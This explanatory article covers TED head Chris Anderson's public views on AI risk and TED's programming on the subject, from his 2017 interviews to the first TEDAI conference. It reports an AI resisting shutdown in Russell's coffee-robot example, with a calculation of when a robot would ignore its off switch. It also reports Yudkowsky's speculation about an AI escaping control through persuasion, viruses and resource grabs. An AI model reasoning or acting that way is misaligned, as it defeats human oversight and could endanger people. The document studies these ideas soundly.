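# Chris Anderson of TED on AI risk: his public views and how TED presents the subject

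## Anderson, TED and his questions about AI before ChatGPT (2001 to 2022)

Chris Anderson (born 1957) is a British-American publisher who ran TED from 2001 until he announced a successor in October 2025. TED is a nonprofit that holds an annual conference of short talks and publishes them free online. As Head of TED, he has also hosted sessions and interviewed speakers, including people who build artificial intelligence (AI) and people who warn against it. TED talks draw roughly a billion views a year, so the way he presents AI reaches many people. His own views on it are harder to establish, because neither his questions nor TED's choice of speakers necessarily reflects them.

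Born in Pakistan to British parents, Anderson began a physics degree at Oxford, switched to philosophy, politics and economics, and graduated in 1978. He worked as a journalist, edited two British home-computer magazines, and then founded a magazine company, Future Publishing, with a $25,000 bank loan. In 1994 he moved to the United States, where his second company published the magazine *Business 2.0* and created the video game site IGN. He made his fortune from popular enthusiasm for computers, though he later spoke against that enthusiasm. In November 2001 his foundation acquired TED, which had begun in 1984 as a conference about technology, entertainment and design. Anderson widened its range to science, politics and global problems, and in 2006 TED began putting its talks online.

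TED's Chris Anderson is not the Chris Anderson who edited *Wired*. That Anderson, born in London in 1961, ran the magazine from 2001 to 2012, wrote *The Long Tail* and co-founded the drone maker 3D Robotics. The two are easy to confuse because both have British roots and careers in technology publishing, both took charge of their best-known institutions in 2001, and the *Wired* editor has a speaker page on TED's website. The *Wired* editor also started a community that builds and races small self-driving cars, so a post about machine learning under the name "Chris Anderson" may well be his, and therefore no evidence of what the head of TED thinks.

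### How TED chooses its speakers

Anderson's title for most of this period was curator, and he programmed the main conference with the help of colleagues. Sponsors take no part in creating the event and do not present on the main stage. Other people have curated some of TED's sister conferences: Bruno Giussani ran TEDGlobal, and Emeka Okafor curated its 2017 edition in Tanzania. Anderson has even less control over TEDx events. Local organisers run them under a free licence and choose their own speakers, so a TEDx talk about the end of the world is not evidence of his judgement, even though the red letters on stage look similar to TED's.

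TED's long-standing slogan, "Ideas Worth Spreading", does not require an idea to be right, and it commits TED to no position on AI. TED2017, held in Vancouver that April, included speakers who disagreed about the risk. Stuart Russell treats the loss of control over machines as a serious technical problem, while the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun considers a runaway machine very unlikely. In a transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, Thrun recalls two sessions about AI from the previous morning, one on robotic overlords and one on the human response.

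### Existential risk, AGI and superintelligence

Readers need to know three terms to follow the interviews. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

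The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, connected these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Wikipedia's *Nick Bostrom*, he argued that a computer with near-human general ability could start an "intelligence explosion", in which improvement happens at machine speed and quickly produces something far more powerful than its makers. Bostrom listed creating such a being as a possible route to human extinction.

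### Two conversations at TED2017

Anderson put a version of that argument to Thrun, who had started Google's self-driving car team and later worked on the online school Udacity. For much of the conversation he asked a curious layman's questions, such as how machine learning works. Thrun explained that engineers used to write millions of lines of rules, whereas a computer can now infer its own rules from examples. He described a program that his Stanford students had trained on 129,000 images of skin conditions. In most cases it classified them at least as accurately as the 25 dermatologists who took the same test. When Thrun said that a phone app had flagged a melanoma after a leading specialist had judged the mole harmless, Anderson called it "incredible" and asked whether the public would get an app to check themselves.

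Then he described "the scary part of this for some people", in which a computer can rewrite its own code. It makes many copies of itself, changes each one, perhaps at random, and tests whether any does better at some goal, such as scoring higher on an intelligence test. It keeps the best and repeats. The worry, Anderson said, was a "runaway effect" in which all is well in the laboratory on Thursday evening and things have gone crazy by Friday morning.

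Thrun said this was possible but very remote. He pointed out that AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, had learned by playing against itself, and that nobody feared it would take over the world, because it could not even play chess. "No, no, no," Anderson answered, objecting that these were all single-domain systems and that one could imagine something broader. He cited a machine the audience had just seen, which seemed nearly able to pass a university entrance test even though it did not understand what it read the way people do.

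The chess point was soon outdated, because in December 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a single learning method that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play. This supported Anderson's objection that the narrowness of one program is weak evidence about its successors, though it did not show that runaway AI was likely. TED released the conversation as *What AI is*, by Thrun and Anderson (2017), and told listeners that Thrun would discuss "why we shouldn't fear runaway AI". That description gives Thrun's conclusion but omits Anderson's resistance, so it does not represent Anderson's opinion. Still, his resistance was mild. He had introduced the fear as other people's, and he argued that a runaway was imaginable, which is a much weaker claim than expecting one.

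Anderson's exchange with Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was shorter and more technical. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, argued that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist interference. In his example, a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee will disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Russell proposed building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them by watching what people choose.

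A small calculation shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to gain its owner 10 points or lose the owner 6. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. Waiting for a sensible owner to decide is worth 5 on average, because the owner will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was worth 10 points, it would gain nothing by waiting.

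Anderson's first question addressed that weakness. He asked what would stop a machine approaching superintelligence from reading literature, discovering that knowledge is better than ignorance, and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that the machine should learn more about human objectives, and that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. It would also have to allow for bias in books, which he said are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men. This answer holds if the learning goes well. A machine that became confident but wrong would lose its reason to defer to humans just when it most needed correction, and Russell conceded in his talk that he did not expect the difficulties to be solved very quickly.

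Anderson then asked whether one could hardwire a single law, that the machine complies whenever any human tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," said Russell, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool. The child should not be able to turn it off on the road. In the calculation above, an owner who decides by tossing a coin lowers the value of waiting to 1 point, below the 2 points for simply acting, so the robot has reason to ignore the switch. How far a machine should defer to a person depends on its estimate of how rational that person is.

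At the end, Anderson told him, "I really, really hope you figure this out for us." Hosts are expected to be gracious when they thank speakers, so the line is weak evidence of Anderson's own views. But in his questions he had gone beyond courtesy by treating control of a superintelligent machine as an open problem that somebody needed to solve.

### Bostrom and the "naive dream"

At TED2019 Anderson interviewed Bostrom about his "vulnerable world hypothesis", and this time Anderson argued in the first person. The subtitling site Amara has the full transcript, titled *How civilization could destroy itself*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

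Bostrom described several ways this could happen. A technology might make mass destruction easy for anyone, as would have been the case if people could set off a nuclear detonation by baking sand in a microwave oven. Others might reward great powers for striking first, or lead billions of people to cause small harms that add up to disaster. His list of candidates included AGI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and swarms of tiny killer drones. Anderson had opened the conversation by crediting Bostrom with the most vivid examples of how AGI "could go horribly wrong", but the two men spent most of it on other subjects.

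Anderson suggested that if huge nuclear reactions were easy to start, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom answered that people can easily do things on purpose that nature never does by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. Anderson also disliked the suggestion that the urn's contents are already settled; he wanted to believe that present decisions determine which balls come out. He was most disturbed by his own extrapolation that if technology keeps making people more powerful at an accelerating rate, at some point a single individual can take everyone down. Bostrom replied that people can also invent ways to control how such powers are used.

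Anderson said most clearly that he had changed his mind when Bostrom argued that a general halt to technological progress was neither feasible nor desirable. "I used to be fully on board with that," Anderson said. He cited the rapid acceleration of globalisation and the technology industry's motto "move fast and break things", and doubted that the world should rush, without restriction, to put a DNA printer in every home and high school laboratory. Bostrom objected that restraint by one nation doesn't help much. Anderson replied that the world had survived the nuclear threat through painful negotiation, and asked whether strict international rules on where synthetic biology takes place should now be a global priority. Bostrom agreed, and suggested that four or five sites in the world might make DNA to order, leaving few choke points to control.

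When Bostrom raised constant surveillance of everyone as a possible remedy, perhaps with AI reviewing the footage, Anderson compared it to the film *Minority Report* and noted that mass surveillance was not a popular term. He was more willing to argue for global governance. He said societies had centralised force whenever technology made roving criminals more dangerous, and asked whether the same logic might apply to the whole world if a small group could one day destroy humanity. Bostrom stressed that surveillance and global governance both carry massive risks of their own.

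Near the end of the conversation, Anderson described as a "naive dream that many of us had" the belief that technology will always be a force for good and that one can go as fast as possible without attending to the consequences. He said anyone who wants the power had better work out how to limit it. He was partly restating Bostrom's theory, and he introduced the conclusion as the logic of that theory, but the word "naive" was his own. Bostrom did not fully agree. He thought carrying on regardless was still a tempting option that might even work, though it would mean remaining vulnerable.

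It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Anderson named AI once, in a list with cyberwarfare and synthetic biology, as a possible source of "serious doom". The restrictions he argued for concerned biology, where a rule can apply to a machine or a laboratory. Bostrom's threshold for devastation was also far below extinction, at something like a billion deaths, so when Anderson asked him how likely it was that "we're doomed", the question covered more than existential risk. Bostrom gave no probability and called himself a "frightened optimist".

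### The Altman interview of April 2021

Anderson returned to AI on his podcast, *The TED Interview*, in an episode with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which would release ChatGPT in November 2022. The episode opened a season on optimism. TED's published description, *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021), defines optimism as a conviction that solutions exist and can work, given attention and resources. This optimism, which TED distinguishes from "blind, hopeful feeling", is compatible with thinking that things are going badly.

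TED's central question was whether AI would drastically improve human lives or destroy humanity as we know it. A longer version of the blurb, TED's *The race to build AI that benefits humanity*, mentioned the unintended harms of Facebook and YouTube and the danger of creating technology that people cannot control. Altman argued that AI could make the future better for everyone and explained what TED called OpenAI's "unusual new business model". OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. This was meant to let OpenAI raise large sums while still putting its public mission first.

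The description is weak evidence of Anderson's views, because it includes no opinion of his on AI and its either-or question is the kind of line used to promote an episode. The choice of guest is more informative. TED openly described AI as a possible threat to humanity, yet opened a season on hope with Altman, the head of a company building it, making the hopeful case. This suggests that the producer didn't think the danger absurd, and perhaps didn't think disaster likely either. Anderson interviewed Altman again, on stage at TED2025, when OpenAI was a far larger company.

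In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, Anderson gave up hosting the podcast. In TED's *Steven Johnson wants to know how enlightenment happens* (2022), he introduced the writer Steven Johnson as the incoming host and "an intellectual soulmate".

Anderson had dropped his uncomplicated faith in technology by 2019 and had been asking about runaway machines since 2017, so ChatGPT can't have prompted either. But when he spoke with Russell and Bostrom, he didn't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe or propose a specific limit on building the systems, though he was willing to seek treaties over synthetic biology. A real change of view after 2022 would mean seeking treaties on AI too, or saying how likely he himself thought the worst outcome was.

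## TED2023: how Anderson presented the promise and the danger of AI (April 2023)

TED2023 ran from 17 to 21 April in Vancouver under the theme "Possibility", five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was the first TED conference to put AI at the centre of its programme. On the opening Monday, Anderson joined an on-stage demonstration by Tom Graham, whose company Metaphysic makes AI-generated video. On the monitors, Graham's words came out in Anderson's voice, and eventually Graham's face turned into Anderson's. Axios' *Postcard from an AI-centric TED* (2023) quoted Graham as saying, "We build this stuff and I'm worried." According to TED's summary of Graham's *The incredible creativity of deepfakes* (2023), the two men also discussed what legal rights people would need to control lifelike copies of themselves.

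Anderson described his outlook that week to Good Good Good (2023), a site that publishes positive news. He said the conference aimed "to understand the world as it really is", rather than to present good news as such. He thought most news was too gloomy, because people evolved to notice threats and because good things take longer to come together. He liked the phrase "determined optimism", by which he meant recognising that people create the future and that it isn't fixed in advance. He wasn't talking about AI in particular, but the same reasoning would support discounting some of the alarm about AI, since people are quick to notice threats, while still acting on it, since they can change the future.

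### Tuesday's session on AI

Anderson hosted the main AI session on Tuesday morning. According to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, he told the audience that AI's arrival was "as significant as the advent of the internet" and called it "the most important conversation we will be having". He added, "For better or worse, we'd better get it right."

Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) lists Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, as the first speaker. He gave a live demonstration in which ChatGPT suggested a meal, drew a picture of it, sent the ingredients to a grocery service and drafted a tweet. It then searched the web to check one of its own answers and wrote code to chart a spreadsheet of about 167,000 AI papers. Brockman argued that people should act as managers, inspecting the machine's work and giving it feedback, and that AI could help them do so as the tasks got harder.

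Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called such systems "shockingly stupid" about common sense and ethics. She doubted that making them bigger would be enough, and compared that approach to trying to reach the Moon by adding an inch at a time to the world's tallest building. According to TED's description of her talk, *Why AI is incredibly smart*, she favoured smaller systems trained on human norms and values. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, warned that unreliable AI would spread falsehoods on a huge scale. He wanted to combine language models with logic-based systems, and in *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023) he called for a global nonprofit body to regulate the technology.

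Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, then urged the United States and its allies to put AI to military use faster than their adversaries. Sal Khan closed the morning by presenting an AI tutor that his online school, Khan Academy, had built on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The session had also opened with OpenAI's technology, and the three critics spoke in between.

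The critics disagreed with one another. Choi and Marcus worried mostly that companies were deploying systems that weren't good enough to trust, while Yudkowsky feared systems that would be far too capable. Someone who accepted Choi's view of the technology in 2023 might reasonably have thought Yudkowsky's catastrophe was a long way off.

The audience was divided too. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reported that in a show of hands on Tuesday, most people said they were excited by AI and most said they were scared of it. The article did not name who had asked. Some people must have raised a hand both times, but they may have been few. If 60 in every 100 had raised a hand each time, as few as 20 might have done so twice. Leberecht (2023), in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, recalled a poll of about 150 guests at a private dinner the next day. One man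 raised his hand when the host asked who was "only concerned", and half the room did when the host asked who was "only excited". The guests at one dinner are a poor sample of the conference, but their answers suggest that many people there were not deeply afraid.

### Anderson's questions to Brockman

After the demonstration, Anderson asked who in the audience now felt they had to rethink how they did things. "It's amazing, but it's also really scary," he said. According to the transcript of Brockman's *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential* (2023), Anderson then began gently, asking how OpenAI, with a few hundred employees, had beaten Google, which had thousands working on AI. Brockman credited progress across the whole industry, some deliberate early choices, and getting very different people to work together.

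Anderson was most interested in emergence, the appearance of new abilities as a system grows. He compared it to an ant colony, which does things no single ant does. Brockman gave an example from OpenAI's early days, when a colleague trained a model only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The model also learned to tell whether a review was positive or negative, and OpenAI concluded that it should build larger ones. When Anderson asked for something that had astonished him, Brockman said that ChatGPT could add two 40-digit numbers. There are far too many such sums to memorise, so it must have learned something like a general method. But it often failed to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one, so it had not fully learned addition.

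Anderson then used the same point to challenge him. If larger systems keep surprising their makers, he asked, "Why isn't there just a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging?"

Brockman had just said that OpenAI was getting better at forecasting. It had predicted how well GPT-4 would do on coding problems by testing models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. That is evidence of predictability, but only for an ability that somebody has thought to measure. He answered the question by saying that these were matters "of degree and scale and timing", and that this was one reason to release AI in stages.

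OpenAI defends this incremental deployment by arguing that a machine's work gets harder to check as its tasks get harder. People can easily check its answer to a school maths problem, but to check its summary of a book they have to read the book. OpenAI concludes that a developer should move up one level of difficulty at a time, and at each level build a record of the machine doing what people intended and find better ways to supervise it. It also argues that public release brings in feedback from millions of users and gives society time to adjust while the systems are still weak.

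Anderson had asked why a terrible ability wouldn't emerge, but Brockman explained how OpenAI hoped to stay in control as abilities grew. Learning from release works if mistakes show up early and people can repair the damage. It works badly if a system behaves well until it is powerful, or if people can't recover from the first serious mistake. Anderson did not follow up on this. He moved on to the critics due later that morning, who thought such systems had no real understanding, and asked whether Brockman could be sure that more scale and human feedback would lead to "truth and wisdom". Brockman said that the short answer was yes, because experts had been wrongly dismissing neural networks for 70 years. Anderson did not follow up on this either, although the sceptics' poor record does not show that the networks would become wise.

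He was tougher about OpenAI's conduct. He had heard that OpenAI began as a nonprofit check on big companies, able to slow the field down if necessary. He said the opposite had arguably happened. Google and Meta had rushed to catch up after ChatGPT's release, and some critics complained that OpenAI was forcing them to release products without proper guardrails "or we die". He asked Brockman to make the case that this was "responsible here and not reckless".

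Brockman admitted that OpenAI would not always get it right. He said the alternative was to build something enormously powerful in secret, work out its safety, and then hope, a plan he had always found terrifying. OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3, an earlier model, mainly for misinformation and for tipping elections. The audience laughed when he said the most common abuse was spam advertising Viagra. The example supports releasing models to learn from how people use them, but it has no bearing on the race Anderson had described, and Brockman never answered that charge.

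Anderson asked Brockman to imagine a box on a table that very probably holds something glorious for everyone. The small print, however, gives a one percent chance that it is Pandora's box and will release "unimaginable evils". Anderson asked whether Brockman would open it.

"Absolutely not," said Brockman. He recalled sitting in a hotel room in Puerto Rico, soon after OpenAI's founding, and asking himself whether he would rather have that box arrive in five years or in 500. He chose 500, because people would have longer to get it right, but he didn't think anyone really had that choice. He argued that computers and algorithms keep improving whatever one laboratory does, and that if nobody combines them, what he called an "overhang" of unused potential builds up. Whoever finally combined them would suddenly have something very powerful, and society would have had no time to prepare.

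This is Brockman's best argument in the conversation, but it assumes that progress would continue at much the same rate without OpenAI. Anderson had supplied the objection himself a few minutes earlier. If ChatGPT made Google and Meta hurry, releasing it sped up that progress. He could have connected the two points and asked whether OpenAI was adapting to the pace of the field or setting it. He also never asked Brockman what he thought the real odds were, or what result would persuade OpenAI to stop.

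Anderson ended by summarising Brockman's view that humanity had given birth to an "extraordinary child" with possible superpowers, and that everyone shared the responsibility of teaching it "to be wise and not to tear us all down". Brockman agreed. The ending was generous, because Anderson had asked one company to defend its decisions and then closed by saying that everyone shared the responsibility.

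VC Cafe (2023), a venture investor's blog, recalled Anderson also asking whether AI development should slow down. He did not ask that in the published conversation, which mentions slowing the field only as something OpenAI was once meant to be able to do.

### Yudkowsky's six minutes

Yudkowsky was a late addition. He told the audience that TED had asked him on the Friday, four days before he spoke, and *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes him as continuing, "So, no slides, six minutes." Anderson explained on stage that TED had wanted a more urgent voice in the discussion. The programme already had two critics of the industry, Choi and Marcus, so somebody had decided that they did not cover the fear of extinction. As host of the session, Anderson very probably had a say in that. Inviting Yudkowsky shows that Anderson thought the argument deserved a hearing, but it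 doesn't show that he believed it.

Yudkowsky had worked since 2001 on how to give a powerful artificial mind preferences that would not lead it to kill everyone, and he thought he had failed. He said nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, because developers adjust enormous tables of numbers until the results improve. He guessed that a system smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT. He said people could probably solve the problem with unlimited time and retries, but they have neither. He thought even the six-month halt proposed in an open letter that March would not be enough.

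Brockman had argued the same morning for deploying AI incrementally and learning from early errors. Yudkowsky's point about retries contradicts this, because he thought the error that mattered would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Anderson did not ask either man to respond to the other.

The questioner appears only as "Host" in transcripts of the discussion after the talk. He is almost certainly Anderson, who had just introduced Yudkowsky and whom TED's photo captions from that session also call "host". He first said that an AI would have to escape its controls and command resources in the real world, and asked for one or two ways this might happen. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can predict the exact moves of a better chess player. He said that if someone sent the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, the cold air would still surprise the people who built it, because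 they would not know the law of nature behind it. He then speculated anyway about superhuman persuasion, a virus that made people easier to persuade, and artificial organisms built from stronger materials than proteins.

Anderson said that Yudkowsky's real guess seemed to be something more devious than any of these, and asked how that could be a likely path. Yudkowsky took this as a question about whether AI would be smarter than he was, said "Absolutely", and got a laugh. Anderson clarified that he was asking why an AI would go in that direction at all, since it has no envy, jealousy or anger.

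Yudkowsky answered that it needs none of them, because almost any goal that can never be fully met gives a system a reason to use more and more material and energy. The system might kill people as a side effect, or because they could build a rival superintelligence. Anderson had heard a simpler version of this argument in 2017, in Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot. He may have asked again for an audience new to the idea, so the question is poor evidence that he found the fear confused.

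In his last question, Anderson said that some people in AI worried that Yudkowsky's views were strong enough to justify extreme responses and could make him "a very destructive figure". He asked whether Yudkowsky drew a line or thought anything was justifiable. Yudkowsky said that the task needed governments and international agreements, which in his view ultimately rest on force, including against countries that have not signed. He said he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that the decisive argument against it was that it would not work.

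Anderson said Yudkowsky was "definitely not the only person" to want some kind of international reckoning. Marcus, for one, had asked for a global regulator earlier in the session. But the remark made Yudkowsky sound closer to Marcus than he was, because Marcus wanted an international body to govern AI and Yudkowsky wanted its development shut down. Anderson could have asked instead whether violence would be wrong even if it did work, or how far states should go against a country that refused to stop.

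TED released Yudkowsky's talk, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*, on 11 July 2023, twelve weeks after he gave it. A local TEDx channel had put it online in May, apparently by accident, and then taken it down. TED normally releases a conference's talks over several months, and it had published Marcus's in May, so the wait was not a sign of reluctance. TED's title turned Yudkowsky's assertion into a question, but its description plainly reported his view that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all".

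### The session on AI and art

Anderson hosted a second group of AI talks on Thursday 20 April, after interviewing TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, mostly about privacy and young users. In the four art talks described on TED's blog (TED, 2023), the curator Eileen Isagon Skyers showed work by artists who use neural networks, and Bilawal Sidhu demonstrated software that turns photographs into three-dimensional scenes. Refik Anadol presented imaginary coral reefs made by a system trained on more than 100 million images, and K Allado-McDowell talked about writing books with AI.

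In the panel that followed, Anderson asked about a market flooded with people who can make art in seconds, the value of creative limits, and whether copyright needed new rules. But Axios' *When humans and machines share a canvas* (2023) found that the session offered little on how AI would affect artists' incomes. Many writers and illustrators feared that employers would settle for "good enough" AI work. All four panellists already used AI tools, and the programme did not include an artist who had lost work to them.

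### How balanced was the programme?

TED's blog described Tuesday's session as a look at reasons to be excited that also "gave space" to people with concerns. The critics got more time than this description suggests. In the recordings TED published, which include the questions, Choi has 16 minutes, Marcus 14 and Yudkowsky about 11, together more than Brockman's 30. Wang has about 10. Only Yudkowsky's talk was mainly about extinction.

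Axios noted that the speakers had paid less attention to jobs, or to the possibility that AI would favour people already rich and powerful while harming those already marginalised. Choi did object that a few companies controlled the largest models. Anderson mentioned the need to rethink work in his first words to the audience after Brockman's talk, but he presented it as a matter of "new possibilities" and did not ask Brockman who might lose by it.

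Attendees disagreed about the result. VC Cafe said TED had balanced AI's promise, danger and limits well, but reported hearing no real answers to the risks. Leberecht, a business writer, found none of the AI builders on stage especially trustworthy. Their concern seemed casual to him, perhaps because of their commercial interests, and Brockman's talk of letting reality hit you in the face reminded him of Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". Anderson had questioned that motto in his conversation with Nick Bostrom four years earlier, but he did not raise it with Brockman.

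A year later, in *TED, AI, and the test of time*, Marcus (2024) credited TED with inviting a dark pessimist and two realists alongside "many optimists". He judged that the realists, Choi and himself, had held up best. Reviewers had found that Khan's tutor made basic mathematical errors, and that a wearable AI assistant launched at the same conference did not work well. But Marcus was judging his own talk, and only after one year. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the early faults he listed are weak evidence about whether the optimists were wrong in the longer run. He also counted it against Yudkowsky that AI had not yet killed anyone on the scale Yudkowsky feared, but Yudkowsky had given no date.

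## What Anderson signed and wrote in his own name (2023 to early 2024)

The firmest evidence of what Anderson believes about AI risk is that he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco nonprofit released on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Anderson appears on the list between the musician Grimes and the actor Ramy Youssef. His affiliation is given as "Dreamer-in-Chief, TED", which rules out his namesake from *Wired*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's staff confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so the signature is very probably real. The date he signed is less certain because the list has no dates and the press release did not name him among the notable signatories. His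 name was on the list by October 2024.

Many people who build the technology also signed the statement, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Stuart Russell, who had discussed his off-switch problem with Anderson in 2017, signed too. None of Meta's leaders had signed when the statement came out. By signing, Anderson and Altman both endorsed the view that extinction is a serious possibility, so any disagreement between them has to be about what OpenAI should do about it.

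### What the signature commits him to

Signing the statement commits a person to very little in the way of policy. Signatories rank the risk of extinction among the world's priorities, but they don't ask for a pause or a law, and they don't say how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one percent can therefore sign as honestly as someone who puts it at fifty percent. Even a one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than Covid-19 caused. Anderson had used the same one percent chance of catastrophe in the Pandora's box question he put to Greg Brockman at TED2023.

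The Center wanted the sentence to be this broad. It hoped to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show people who took them seriously how many others did too. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in the press release and called for guardrails and institutions before the danger arrived. He also said governments and companies should deal with the harm AI was already doing. Signing the statement did not mean endorsing these further views.

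Still, nobody who thinks human extinction from AI is a fantasy, or too remote to deserve attention now, could sign the statement in good faith. In 2017 Anderson had introduced the runaway machine as something that scared "some people"; by signing, he made the concern his own. The statement compares AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and in 2019 he had pointed to nuclear negotiations as a precedent when he argued for strict international rules on synthetic biology. It would be consistent of him to want such rules for AI as well, but he didn't sign anything calling for them.

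Other people have since used his name to persuade. *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists him among notable people who take the danger seriously. His signature is weak evidence about the danger itself. He is not an AI researcher, and he had learned much of what he knew from people who also signed, so his judgment was not independent of theirs. He had, however, heard the arguments at unusual length, including from people who thought them wrong.

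### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, two months before the statement came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter with a much more specific demand. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly.

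The laboratories were supposed to use those months to write shared safety rules with outside experts, who would then audit compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. They wanted to halt what they called a "dangerous race" to ever larger and less predictable models, but not AI research in general.

The statement and the letter differed in more than strength. The letter also dealt with propaganda and the loss of jobs, so a person could sign it without expecting AI to kill everyone. Gary Marcus, whose main worry was unreliable AI, signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could endorse the statement while their companies went on training larger models. Some people signed both. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* names one of them, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern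 AI.

One respectable reason to accept the statement but reject the pause is Brockman's warning that holding back leads to a sudden jump later, which Anderson heard on stage four weeks after the letter came out. The letter's supporters could reply that a jump is less dangerous if people have spent the interval working out how to make it safely. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether six months would have produced safety rules that worked, and nobody knew that.

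It is not known whether Anderson signed the letter. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early names, has 1,341 entries and does not include him. But the Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures, so the blog's list covers only about four percent of them. His opinion of the letter is also unclear. He told the TED2023 audience that AI was "really scary", but he could still have considered a pause unworkable.

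### What he said about his own worries

Anderson's fullest comment on AI in his own words in 2023 came in an advertisement, TED's 28 September announcement of its first AI conference. "Developments in AI these past 12 months have taken my breath away," he said. He called this the early stage of one of the biggest technological transformations in history, and said covering AI was now "the single most important part of our mission for the foreseeable future".

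In the announcement, Anderson promised "next-level amazingness that's just around the corner" and "full voice to the skeptical and the worried". He was right to mention both groups, since people who doubt that AI works well need a different answer from people who fear it will work too well. But he spoke of the worried as other people and did not say he was one of them. TED was selling tickets, so the announcement should not be read as his considered verdict on the risk. It does show how much the speed of AI's progress had impressed him, which is the closest he came there to describing a change of mind, but that could have made him either more hopeful or more fearful.

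He discussed his "concerns about artificial intelligence" with the editor James Harding in a 27-minute episode of Tortoise's podcast *News Meeting*, released around the time his book *Infectious Generosity* was published in January 2024. Tortoise did not specify the concerns in its description of the episode, which it titled after a different worry, that the internet is making people meaner.

That was closer to the subject of the book, in which Anderson argues that people can use the internet to spread kindness. He explained the idea to *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* (2024) on 26 January 2024 without mentioning AI. Asked whether generosity could go viral or whether the algorithms had to change first, he said both. He wanted the public to put pressure on social media companies, but he also thought serious efforts were under way inside most of them, and that users could do a lot in the meantime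 by being more playful and daring. He believed social media had gone wrong in important ways, but the remedies he mentioned were persuasion and better behaviour, and he did not call for legislation. He may well think differently about machines that could cause extinction, because waiting for companies to improve would be much riskier.

### The first TEDAI conference

The conference he had advertised took place in San Francisco on 17 and 18 October 2023. The first day was at the Herbst Theatre, and Anderson hosted it with the entrepreneur Sam De Brouwer. According to Ars Technica's *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we've created "the new electricity"* (2023), he thought the 30-plus talks might be "the most TED content in a single day". Panels and workshops followed the next morning.

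Anderson was less responsible for this programme than for the main conference's. Sam and Walter De Brouwer curated it in collaboration with TED, and Anderson credited them with assembling it. TED announced 34 speakers and performers, more than half of whom worked for technology companies or invested in them. Critics were a minority, though not a token one, and included Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and had helped organise the pause letter.

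Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and founder of several AI companies, opened the day by comparing AI to electricity. He sees the technology's faults as engineering problems. In his view, a model that repeats social prejudices, for example, can be trained further on people's judgements of its answers. Dücker (2024), in *Insights from TED's first AI conference*, reports that Ng rejected a moratorium and told the audience, "We don't need less AI, we need more." Ng also compared AI to aviation, which strict engineering has made very safe. Aviation is a good model for systems whose failures people can survive and study, but not for the kind of failure Eliezer Yudkowsky had described at TED2023, which would leave no one to investigate it.

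Tegmark argued that almost none of the benefits people want from AI require superintelligence. He thought companies were hurrying to build it anyway, without a convincing safety plan. He proposed that people specify exactly what a program must and must not do, and that an AI write the program along with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because they could check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. The hard part is writing the specification, because nobody knows how to state "do not harm humanity" as precisely as "never send money without a password".

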